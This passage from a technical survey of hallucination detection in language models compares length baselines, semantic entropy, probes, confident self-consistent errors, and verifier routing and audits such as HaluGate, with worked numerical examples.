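| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Semantic entropy had a higher average than every length measure for both models, but it beat the best length measure by only about 0.02. For Mistral, the length of a single answer did better than perplexity and about as well as EigenScore.

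More complex detectors can also partly measure answer length. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together. Without a length baseline, a study can't show how much a complex detector adds beyond length.

Length is easy to change without affecting whether an answer is true. If an operator asked for more detail, every answer would get longer, and a detector that relies on length might then flag far more correct answers. The usefulness of length also depends on the prompt. When the models had no example answers to follow, average length scored only 0.680 for Llama and 0.645 for Mistral.

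### Clues in the benchmark

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that in four of them, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A detector that reads the model's internal states can then score well by picking up differences in wording between the two, even if the states contain no information about truth.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured this effect with a control that compares only the wording of the answers. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four datasets. Their probe, DRIFT, which measures how the model's internal states change between layers, scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions instead, DRIFT scored 0.62.

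The other two datasets do not put the answers in the prompt. DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 across 12 open models on one of them, HaluBench, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56. This is good evidence that probes can detect some hallucinations that repeated sampling misses. However, the control that reads only wording scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results, so part of the probes' success may come from the wording.

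The remaining dataset, RAGTruth, contains answers based on supplied documents, in which experts marked the errors. SAPLMA scored 0.46 on it with Llama 3.3 70B, slightly worse than guessing. In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on RAGTruth tasks.

This difference is probably due in part to who wrote the answers. Li and colleagues had each target model write new answers, which GPT-4o-mini then labelled. Hussain and Kantarcioglu seem to have used the answers that came with the dataset, so the model only read text that other models had written. They also had only 500 examples in total for training and testing.

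Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their detailed results range from 0.39 to 0.78. The highest score came from a probe that measures how much the model's internal states vary across ten sampled answers. RAGTruth is therefore a hard test for most of these detectors, but perhaps not all.

### Newer models

The models in these comparisons are all open, and most are small. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 detectors on newer closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is older than the GPT-6.2 models described earlier but much closer to them than Llama 3.1 8B is. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, used seven sets of tasks, which included answering financial questions and reading amounts from handwritten cheques.

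On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, so on some tasks it was no better than guessing. The best detector for each task scored between 0.67 and 0.81, but TopK, which had the highest average over all seven tasks, averaged only 0.69. Because GPT-5.4's interface provided limited probabilities, TopK measured only how much the model's average token probability varied across repeated answers.

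Semantic entropy often failed because the sampled answers all landed in one group. Depending on the task, this happened for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations. The entropy is then zero, just as it is when the samples all agree on a correct answer.

These figures probably overstate how consistently the models repeated their errors. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a vector and grouped answers whose vectors were similar enough, instead of using an entailment model. Two amounts that differ by one digit could therefore end up in the same group.

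The cheque results suggest that this happened. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50, while a version that used how similar the same answers were, without grouping them, scored 0.77. The answers differed, but grouping them removed the differences.

Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers that combined token probabilities with disagreement among answers. The best of these was within 0.05 of the top AUROC in 20 of 26 combinations of model and task, which makes it a fairly safe choice for an operator who has labelled answers. The classifiers' accuracy depended on the sampling temperature. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered their average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.46 on one set of ambiguous questions, but increased it from 0.63 to 0.71 on another set of questions.

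The test sets had only 30 to 200 questions each, and the top detector's margin of error always overlapped with that of at least one other. The results are therefore stronger evidence that standard semantic entropy can fail on newer models than that any particular detector should replace it.

### Long answers

Evidence about long answers from the newest models is especially limited. Pawar and colleagues tested them on only 30 questions, each with several parts. On GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 and the best detectors 0.73. Llama 3.3 70B hallucinated in every answer, so the researchers had no correct answers to compare and couldn't calculate an AUROC for it.

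Even one sentence can be too large a unit to score. Bouchard and colleagues counted about five claims per sentence in their texts, and their detectors that scored each claim separately did better than those that scored whole sentences.

The entity probes described in the previous section have given the most encouraging results for long answers, but they detect only invented entities and need access to the model's internal states.

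### From AUROC to false alarms

A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are hallucinations, and its detector has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%. The detector flags 350 hallucinations and 1,900 of the 9,500 correct answers, so its precision is 350 out of 2,250, or 15.6%. The other 150 hallucinations are among the 7,750 answers it clears, so 1.9% of those are wrong.

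This imaginary detector is better than most of the real ones above. Its recall of 70% and false positive rate of 20% correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83 if the scores of correct and hallucinated answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The next table uses the same assumption to show what other AUROCs would mean for an operator who wants to catch 70% of hallucinations.

| AUROC | Correct answers flagged | Precision if 5% of answers are hallucinations | Precision if 1% are |
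|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 57% | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.70 | 41% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.83 | 20% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 27% | 6.7% |

On a benchmark such as HaluBench, where half the examples are hallucinations, the detector in the example would have a precision of 78%.

The verifier's workload hardly falls as models hallucinate less, because most flags are false alarms. If the system in the example hallucinated in only 100 of its 10,000 answers, the detector would still flag 2,050 answers, 70 of them hallucinations. The verifier would check about 29 answers for every hallucination the detector caught, up from about six.

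To keep precision at 15.6%, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate from 20% to 3.8% without losing any recall. Raising the threshold wouldn't work, because the detector would also miss more hallucinations. The system would need a better detector, or a verifier that is accurate enough and cheap enough to run on many false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that recall stays at 70%. Recall could fall if the errors that remain in better models are ones the models generate consistently or with high probability.

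False alarms also accumulate in long answers. Suppose a detector scores each claim separately and wrongly flags 10% of true claims. If those mistakes are independent, an answer consisting of 20 true claims has an 88% chance of at least one flag.

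## Which hallucinations look normal, and which correct answers look wrong?

Detectors that score deviation rely on wrong answers being unusual, so they can miss errors that the model repeats and flag good answers that vary. If a model answers "Sydney" all ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, its semantic entropy is zero and the system releases the error. If the model names ten different good novels when asked to recommend one about the sea, the entropy is 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten samples, and the system flags a good answer.

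Some consistent errors are unsurprising because the model never learned the right answer. A more surprising case is a model that answers a plain question correctly every time, but gives a wrong answer with high certainty after a small change to the prompt.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for such cases in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025). They asked each question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 0.5, and treated the model as knowing the answer only if its replies consistently matched the reference answer exactly.

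They then repeated the question with one of two texts in front of it, neither of which changes the right answer. In the first, someone with a big school project asks for help "with some of the tricky parts". The second, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that Bob only needs to pass.

The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next highest, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from hallucinations, using equal numbers of both. Even so, between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations counted as certain. For example, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B had correctly named Scholastic as a publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the school-project text, it answered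 "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99 and a semantic entropy of almost zero.

These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. When certainty was measured by token probability, 28% of the trivia questions that made the base Mistral model hallucinate with certainty with either text did so with both. The overlap was 5% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size.

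However, some of the "errors" that models were certain about are probably correct answers. One of the six examples that Simhi and colleagues print is a question about who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the supposed hallucination is Molly Parker, from the 2018 remake. In another example, they mark "species richness" as wrong for the number of species in an area, although it is the standard term in ecology. A model may well be certain of a correct alternative, so labeling mistakes like these would inflate the share of certain hallucinations.

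### Sorting hallucinations by knowledge and certainty

Later that year, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorted hallucinations into four categories.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **The model doesn't know it** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

In the same six-answer test, three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got about two-thirds of the trivia questions right all six times and about 30% wrong all six times, so few questions were hard to classify.

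The researchers then tried a wider range of prompts, including ordinary instructions to an assistant and explicit requests for accuracy. The models gave wrong answers to 4% to 6% of the trivia questions they knew, and to 7% to 14% of the known questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

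To check the knowledge categories, Simhi and colleagues steered the models by shifting their internal activations away from those typical of hallucinations and towards those typical of correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the right answer. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of hallucinations about known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the others. The difference supports the categories, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

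Between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations about known facts were made with certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. But hallucinations about known facts are a small group. For Mistral 7B, 65% of the trivia questions counted as known, and it got about 5% of those wrong under realistic prompts, or 3% of all the questions. It never answered another 32% correctly. If it kept failing on those, errors about known facts would make up roughly 9% of its errors, and those made with certainty less than 2%. Uninformed guesses can also be made with certainty, but the study did not measure how often.

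Simhi and colleagues also tested how well different methods stop high-certainty hallucinations about known facts. Prompting methods, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, stopped the smallest share, and methods that withhold uncertain answers stopped the next smallest. An ordinary probe did better. The best method was a probe trained on a set adjusted so that 65% of the examples were these errors, but it improved on existing methods by only 1% to 5%. Methods based on certainty performed well on hallucinations as a whole, so an average score would have hidden their weakness on this group.

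The researchers deliberately induced the hallucinations, and they acknowledge that naturally occurring ones may have different causes and properties.

### How many errors are certain?

One reply to these findings is that models make only some of their errors with high certainty, so a deviation score can still catch many of the others. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured what share of all a model's errors were high-certainty, whether or not the model knew the right answer. They counted an error as high-certainty if the model's certainty exceeded its average for correct answers. The table gives their results for trivia questions, with certainty measured by agreement among repeated answers.

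| Model | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers that were certain | Certain errors as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 20.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 53.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.8% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.7% | 41.9% | 10.4% |

The larger models made fewer errors, but a greater share of those errors were made with certainty. That share depends heavily on how certainty is measured. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 32% by token probability and 78% by the probability the model gave when asked whether its answer was true.

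Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter definition, calling an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

They then measured how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

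| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe tested on its own question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe tested on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy can have an AUROC below 0.5 on self-consistent errors because some correct answers vary more than these errors do. Suppose every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, and so do 90% of correct answers. A randomly chosen error then ties with a randomly chosen correct answer 90% of the time and looks less suspicious the other 10%. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.45.

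A detector's AUROC over all errors is the average of its AUROCs on inconsistent and self-consistent errors, weighted by how common each kind is. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, semantic entropy scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.52 on self-consistent ones. If 20% of errors were self-consistent, the overall AUROC would be about 0.84. If 53% were, it would be about 0.71. This is only a rough illustration, because those shares come from Xu and colleagues' looser definition of self-consistent errors, but it suggests that deviation remains informative, though less so as self-consistent errors become more common.

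The share of errors that are consistent may be even higher in the strongest current models. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.2 Astra rarely succeeded on a retry after failing, though it may not have repeated the same wrong answer. A system that routes answers only by consistency would never send a consistent error to the verifier.

### Why models give the same false answer

One cause of consistent errors is false statements in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and give conspiracy theories as an example. Common misconceptions are especially likely to become consistent errors because many people repeat them.

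Xu and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional entities, with some false answers mixed in. As they added more false data, confident errors increased quickly when most of the false answers to a question agreed, but rose more slowly or even declined when the false answers were more varied. In the varied case, the models still made mistakes but were less likely to settle firmly on one wrong answer.

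The model also made errors it was certain about when all the training data was correct. Each of these errors resembled, on average, 27 training questions that shared the same answer, so the model may have applied that answer too widely. Removing the training questions most similar to these errors and retraining lowered the overall error rate from 6.8% to 3.8%, and the share of errors the model was certain about from 9.9% to 3.8%.

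Another cause is training and testing that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer would lose nine points, and guessing would raise the average score only if the chance of being right were above 90%.

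Rewarding models for guessing explains why they sound confident, but it explains less well why they repeat the same error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A user who saw only one of these replies would see no sign of doubt, but a self-consistency detector would flag it.

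### Do post-training and longer reasoning make wrong answers more confident?

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. This post-training often makes models overconfident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question and defined confidence as the share with the most common meaning. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

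Across more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while post-trained models were often overconfident. The type of post-training seems to matter. A version of Mistral 7B trained to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on which of two answers people preferred made its calibration much worse.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining tends to correct mismatches between a base model's confidence and its accuracy. If the model has 70% confidence on questions it gets right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering that confidence. Training that rewards preferred or correct answers doesn't necessarily correct such mismatches.

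*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also notes that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards tends to worsen calibration. It proposes an extra reward for correct answers that agree with the model's other samples and for wrong answers that disagree with them, which would make consistency a better signal of correctness.

Simhi and colleagues similarly found that Mistral's hallucinations were more certain after instruction tuning. About 20% of the base model's hallucinations about known facts had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A threshold chosen for the base model would therefore miss more errors after post-training. Ranking answers by probability could still be useful if the probabilities of correct answers also rose.

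The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" when it reasoned for longer, though the answer was still wrong. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model can reinforce an early mistake when it reflects on its reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), prompting a model to reason step by step improves its answers but makes the remaining errors harder to detect.

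Reasoning can make correct answers look uncertain. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the others. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder competition problems.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models usually stated lower confidence in hallucinated answers than in correct ones, but their confidence in hallucinated answers was often still high. In one DeepSeek setting, average confidence was nearly the same for both.

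### Correct answers that look wrong

In both studies by Simhi and colleagues, many correct answers fell below the certainty threshold even though the models had learned the facts. Several features of a question or answer can cause such false alarms.

**Open questions.** Suppose a user asks for the name of any African country, and four of ten answers are Kenya, three are Nigeria, two are Ghana and one is Egypt. Every answer is correct, but the semantic entropy is 1.28 nats, higher than the 0.80 in the earlier example where three of ten answers about Australia's capital were wrong. If "Egypt" is a single token with probability 0.1, its perplexity is 10, which also looks suspicious. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* points out that agreement is a sign of correctness when correct answers share one meaning and wrong answers are scattered. Correct answers to an open question may not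 share one meaning.

**Correct answers about rare facts can look wrong.** The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud, which replaced Koror in 2006. A model trained on few mentions of this fact might name Ngerulmud in six of ten samples and Koror in four. If the original reply was Ngerulmud, the four Koror samples contradict it, which is enough for the system in the sotorasib example to flag the correct answer. A detector that compares word ranks with Wikipedia would also score the name as unusual.

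**Specialist vocabulary.** The standard antidote for paracetamol overdose is acetylcysteine, also called N-acetylcysteine or NAC. If five of ten correct answers say "acetylcysteine", three say "N-acetylcysteine" and two say "NAC", and the entailment model doesn't classify the names as equivalent, the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats instead of zero. A detector that measures distance from everyday text may also flag the answer.

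Some evidence suggests that token-based scores work less well on medical questions. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the effective-rank detector, also tested a score that averages uncertainty over tokens. Its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.60 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.62 to 0.69 on three other question sets. Semantic entropy scored 0.80 to 0.85 on the same biomedical questions, so confusion over names did not prevent it from working well. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether vocabulary caused the difference.

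Correct answers in less-used languages can look wrong. In Welsh, for example, the first letters of a word can change depending on the word before it. A model asked in Welsh where the Welsh parliament sits might answer "Caerdydd" (Cardiff) five times and "yng Nghaerdydd" (in Cardiff) five times. An entailment model trained on little Welsh might put these in separate groups, giving an entropy of 0.69 nats. A word-rank table built from English text would treat almost every Welsh word as rare. Simhi, Tan, Xu and their colleagues all used English question sets, so their results can't show how common this problem is.

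**Cautious wording.** Suppose a model answers "Canberra" five times and "Probably Canberra" five times. The plain answer entails the cautious one but not the reverse, so a strict detector separates them and again gets an entropy of 0.69 nats. Caution can also raise perplexity. If each word is one token, and the model gives "Probably" a probability of 0.05 and "Canberra" 0.9, the cautious answer has a perplexity of 4.7, compared with 1.1 for the plain answer if that also has a probability of 0.9. A detector that penalises caution in this way would favour the confident guessing that Kalai and colleagues want developers to stop rewarding.

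## How does a system choose which answers to re-route?

The simplest rule is to send the verifier every answer whose deviation score crosses a threshold. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue and colleagues instead propose accepting answers when the target model's samples disagree very little and rejecting them when the samples disagree a lot. Their system calls a second model only for the cases in between, where the score is least informative. They chose this design after finding that better measures of disagreement could improve detection only slightly.

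### How much can repeated answers reveal?

Semantic entropy, mean pairwise distance and several similar scores are all computed from the same table of comparisons between sampled answers, and differ only in the formula. To estimate how well any such formula could do, Xue and colleagues used a graph neural network, which treats the answers as points joined by links of varying strength and can learn a wide range of formulas. They trained it on tables for answers that GPT-4 had labelled as correct or hallucinated, and tested it on separate examples.

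They did this for three models on two question sets. The best existing formula varied between settings, but it nearly matched the network in each one. The network's performance is only an estimate of the ceiling, since a different network, or one trained on more data, might find a pattern that this one missed. The estimate also applies only to methods that use the table of comparisons, not to those that use token probabilities or internal states.

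The researchers then added a second model, the verifier, which answers the same question ten times without seeing the target model's answers. The entailment model compares each target answer with each verifier answer, producing a second table of scores. The cross-model distance is one minus the average score in this table. If the verifier were always right and the entailment model accurate, that average would equal the target model's chance of being right. Real verifiers make mistakes, but a network trained on both tables still clearly beat one trained on the first table alone. Some verifiers helped even though they were weaker than the target model. A weighted average of the two distances did almost as well as the network.

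### Checking the middle band

Asking a second model about every question is expensive, so the two-stage method uses three thresholds to limit the calls:

1. The system samples ten answers from the target model and computes their mean pairwise distance. If it is below *t*₁, the system accepts the answer.
2. If the distance is above a higher threshold, *t*\*, the system rejects the answer as a hallucination.
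3. Otherwise, the system samples ten answers from the verifier and computes the cross-model distance. It accepts the answer if this is below *t*₂ and rejects it if not.

The operator chooses *p*, the share of questions to send to the verifier, and sets the first two thresholds so that this share of questions falls between them.

Suppose *t*₁ is 0.2, *t*\* is 0.6 and *t*₂ is 0.5. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, seven answers were Canberra, two were Sydney and one was Melbourne, which gave a distance of 0.46. This is between *t*₁ and *t*\*, so the system calls the verifier, which answers Canberra nine times and Sydney once. Of the 100 cross-model pairs, 7 × 9 + 2 × 1 = 65 agree, so the cross-model distance is 0.35, which is below *t*₂, and the system accepts. If the verifier had answered Sydney nine times and Canberra once, only 25 pairs would agree, and the system would reject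 at a distance of 0.75. The system ignores the first score once the verifier has answered, so a bad verifier can override a good target model.

### What the verifier costs and gains

Xue and colleagues estimate the extra computation, relative to the cost of self-consistency checking alone, as

extra cost = *p* × *N*ᵥ / *N*ₜ,

where *N*ᵥ and *N*ₜ are the numbers of parameters in the verifier and the target model. The formula follows from a rule of thumb that a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Checking 40% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter verifier adds 0.4 × 70/7 = 4 times the original detection cost, for a total of five times. With the two models swapped, the extra cost is only 4%.

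The formula leaves out the entailment model, which Xue and colleagues say uses less than 9% as much compute as the verifier. It also assumes both models process the same number of tokens, so a reasoning model used as the verifier would need far more compute than the formula predicts.

The researchers tested 20 target-verifier pairs, drawn from five open models, on three question sets. The two-stage method beat self-consistency alone in every case. The table gives the average results with the strongest verifier, Llama 3 70B.

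| Question set | Largest gain in AUROC | Verifier calls for 70% of the gain | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

The gain is substantial, but to keep 95% of it, the system still has to call the verifier on 72% to 86.5% of questions. An operator who accepts 70% of the gain can skip more than half of the calls. If every call contributed equally, keeping 70% of the gain would require 70% of the calls, so the middle band does contain the more useful cases.

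When the verifier was weaker than the target model, the AUROC rose with the number of calls up to a point and then fell. On a small budget, the best verifier was often Mixtral, which has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them for each token.

All five models date from 2023 and 2024. The method also needs labelled answers to set its thresholds, and Xue and colleagues used 400 questions for this. Thresholds chosen on one set of questions worked nearly as well on other questions from the same dataset.

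### Errors that never reach the verifier

In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, the question is who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Llama 3 70B named Elkie Brooks in nine of ten answers and Chris Rea, the correct singer, in one. Mixtral, a weaker model, named Rea all ten times. The cross-model distance was 0.922, which would have exposed the error. But the distance among Llama's own answers was only 0.183, so with *t*₁ at 0.2, the system would accept the answer at the first stage and never query Mixtral.

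Lowering *t*₁ to 0.1 would catch this error, but not one that the model repeats in all ten samples, where the distance is about zero. To catch those errors, the system has to verify answers on which all the samples agree, and most of these are correct. If 8,000 of 10,000 answers are unanimous and 2% of those, or 160, are wrong, the system has to check all 8,000 to find the 160 errors, or 50 answers for each error. This problem gets worse if stronger models make a larger share of their mistakes consistently, as the evidence on confident errors suggests.

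The method can also reject good answers because they differ widely from one another. The ten good novels about the sea from the earlier example have a distance of 0.9, so the system rejects them without verification. Sending high-disagreement answers to the verifier as well would fix this, but it would require more calls.

### Random audits

A random audit verifies some of the answers that the first stage cleared. It catches few errors, because auditing 5% of those answers catches at most about 5% of the errors the first stage missed. In the example above, 400 checks would reveal about eight of the 160 missed errors.

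Audits are more useful for measuring how many errors get through. If a person checks 500 cleared answers and finds ten wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1% to 3.6%. Without an audit, an operator may not know that the system is failing. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) built a system in which a small model solved school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini judged the solutions. They repeatedly retrained the small model on corrections to the solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. Based on GPT-4o-mini's judgments, the error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3%. The true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, because the retraining damaged the small model and the judge missed many of its mistakes. Without retraining, the true rate stayed near 13%.

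In a separate simulation, Rajput and colleagues used audits to correct errors as well as count them. Auditing 40% of items at random and retraining on the results lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, since most audits fell on items that the verifier already judged well. Using four verifiers with independent weaknesses lowered it to 14%, but required four calls per item. The simulation used a simple classification task, so the exact trade-off won't be the same for language models.

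An audit of accepted answers is only as reliable as the check it uses. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a test in which a second model re-examined 300 claims that a cardiology system had accepted. It disputed 11 of them, or 3.7%. The test cost only $6.34 for 906 judgements, including those on flagged claims. But the second model failed to confirm 50 of 284 hallucinations that people had identified, so 3.7% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate.

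### Routing by stakes or topic

A system can also decide what to verify by how much harm an error would do. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *r* the share of errors that the verifier catches, *H* the cost of a wrong answer reaching the user and *v* the cost of verification. Ignoring correct answers that the verifier rejects, verification is worthwhile when

*q* × *r* × *H* > *v*.

Verifying a unanimous answer saves money on average when an error would cost more than about 56 cents, assuming that 2% of unanimous answers are wrong, the verifier catches 90% of errors and each check costs one cent. A wrong answer to a film trivia question may cost less than that, but a wrong answer about a drug dose would cost far more. The system should therefore verify the answer about the dose even if the target model gives the same one ten times.

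The software in *vLLM Semantic Router* lets an operator write rules that combine signals, such as whether a question is factual and which subject it concerns. Each rule has its own detector settings, so a medical service could block flagged answers while a general chatbot only adds a warning. The rules fail if the software misreads the subject, for example by treating a question about mixing medicines with alcohol as one about cocktails.

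*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) likewise recommends choosing an action according to harm, reversibility, coverage and cost. These factors should not affect the judgement of whether the evidence supports a claim. It also points out that a cautious system can look reliable just by escalating almost everything, so an accuracy figure means little unless the resulting workload is reported with it.

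### Routing before the model answers

Some systems choose a route from the question alone. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, introduce HalluciBot, a small classifier that predicts whether a question will lead to a wrong answer. To train it, they had GPT-3.5 reword each of about 370,000 questions in five ways and answer all six versions. They labelled a question as risky if any of the six answers was wrong.

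These labels depend on reference answers rather than on agreement, so a question that GPT-3.5 always gets wrong in the same way counts as risky. In principle, HalluciBot can therefore catch consistent errors that middle-band routing misses.

On the test questions, HalluciBot had a recall of 82.6% and a precision of 70.3%, for an F1 score of 76.0%. That is only slightly better than the 74.4% a classifier would have scored by flagging every question, since 59% of them were risky. HalluciBot also flagged about half of the safe questions. About 94% of the test questions were multiple-choice, so the result is a poor guide to performance on open questions. An operator would also need new labels for any model whose weaknesses differ from GPT-3.5's.

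Watson and colleagues also tested what to do with risky questions. Among 948 that GPT-3.5 had to answer without a source passage, switching to a version with a passage changed HalluciBot's prediction to "safe" in 60% of cases. Rewording the question did so in only 9.7%. These are changes in HalluciBot's predictions, so the answers themselves may not have improved as much.

A system can also choose what to re-route by using a probe that reads the target model's state before the model answers. *HALP* (2026) applies such a probe to models that answer questions about images, and suggests sending high-risk questions to a stronger model or declining to answer them.

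### HaluGate

In December 2025, vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, introduced HaluGate in *Token-Level Truth*. HaluGate is a working system that combines routing by question with a check of the answer. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model calls a search tool, which returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model's answer gives a date of 1950 and a height of 500 metres.

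HaluGate looks for unsupported claims in three steps. A small classifier first determines, in about 12 milliseconds, whether the question needs a factual check. Requests for poems or code skip the remaining steps. A second model then uses the tool's result and the question to mark each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. For example, it flags "1950" and "500 meters". Finally, an entailment model compares each flagged phrase with the tool's result and labels it a contradiction or unverifiable, or drops the flag if the result supports it.

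HaluGate compares an answer with a tool result or document, so it can catch an error even when the model repeats it consistently. If the model gave "1950" ten times in a row, the answer would still contradict the tool's result. HaluGate can't check a factual answer when there is no tool result or document to compare it with. It marks such answers as unverified, and another system could use that mark to send them to a verifier with a search tool.

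Token detection alone had an F1 score of only 59%. vLLM reports that it missed nearly half of the hallucinations (an implied recall of about 53%) and that a third of its flags were wrong. The entailment step can remove false flags, but it checks only flagged phrases, so it can't recover hallucinations that the detector missed. Even if it removed every false flag and kept every correct one, the F1 score would rise only to about 69%. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the three steps together.

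The full check typically adds 76 milliseconds, or 162 in slow cases, which is little compared with the seconds a model may take to write an answer. vLLM's estimate of the saving from the first step seems too high. It reports a 72.2% efficiency gain when about 35% of questions are non-factual, but skipping those questions saves only about 35% of the later work unless they come with unusually long documents.

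### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Each of these routes requires a threshold, and a threshold that meets an operator's target on a sample of labelled answers may miss it on new answers. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a way to choose thresholds with a guarantee. Its task is to predict which of two responses people would prefer. A cheap model judges first and passes the case to a stronger one if it isn't confident enough. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

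The operator chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, *α*, and the acceptable chance, *δ*, that the true rate exceeds *α*. The procedure starts with the strictest confidence threshold, counts the disagreements among the labelled cases that pass it, and uses that count to calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It then loosens the threshold step by step and stops at the last one before the bound exceeds *α*.

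Suppose *α* and *δ* are both 10%. At one threshold, 200 labelled cases pass and 12 are wrong, an observed rate of 6%. The upper bound is about 8.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. At the next threshold, 300 cases pass and 24 are wrong. The observed rate of 8% is below the target, but the upper bound of about 10.4% is above it, so the procedure keeps the previous threshold.

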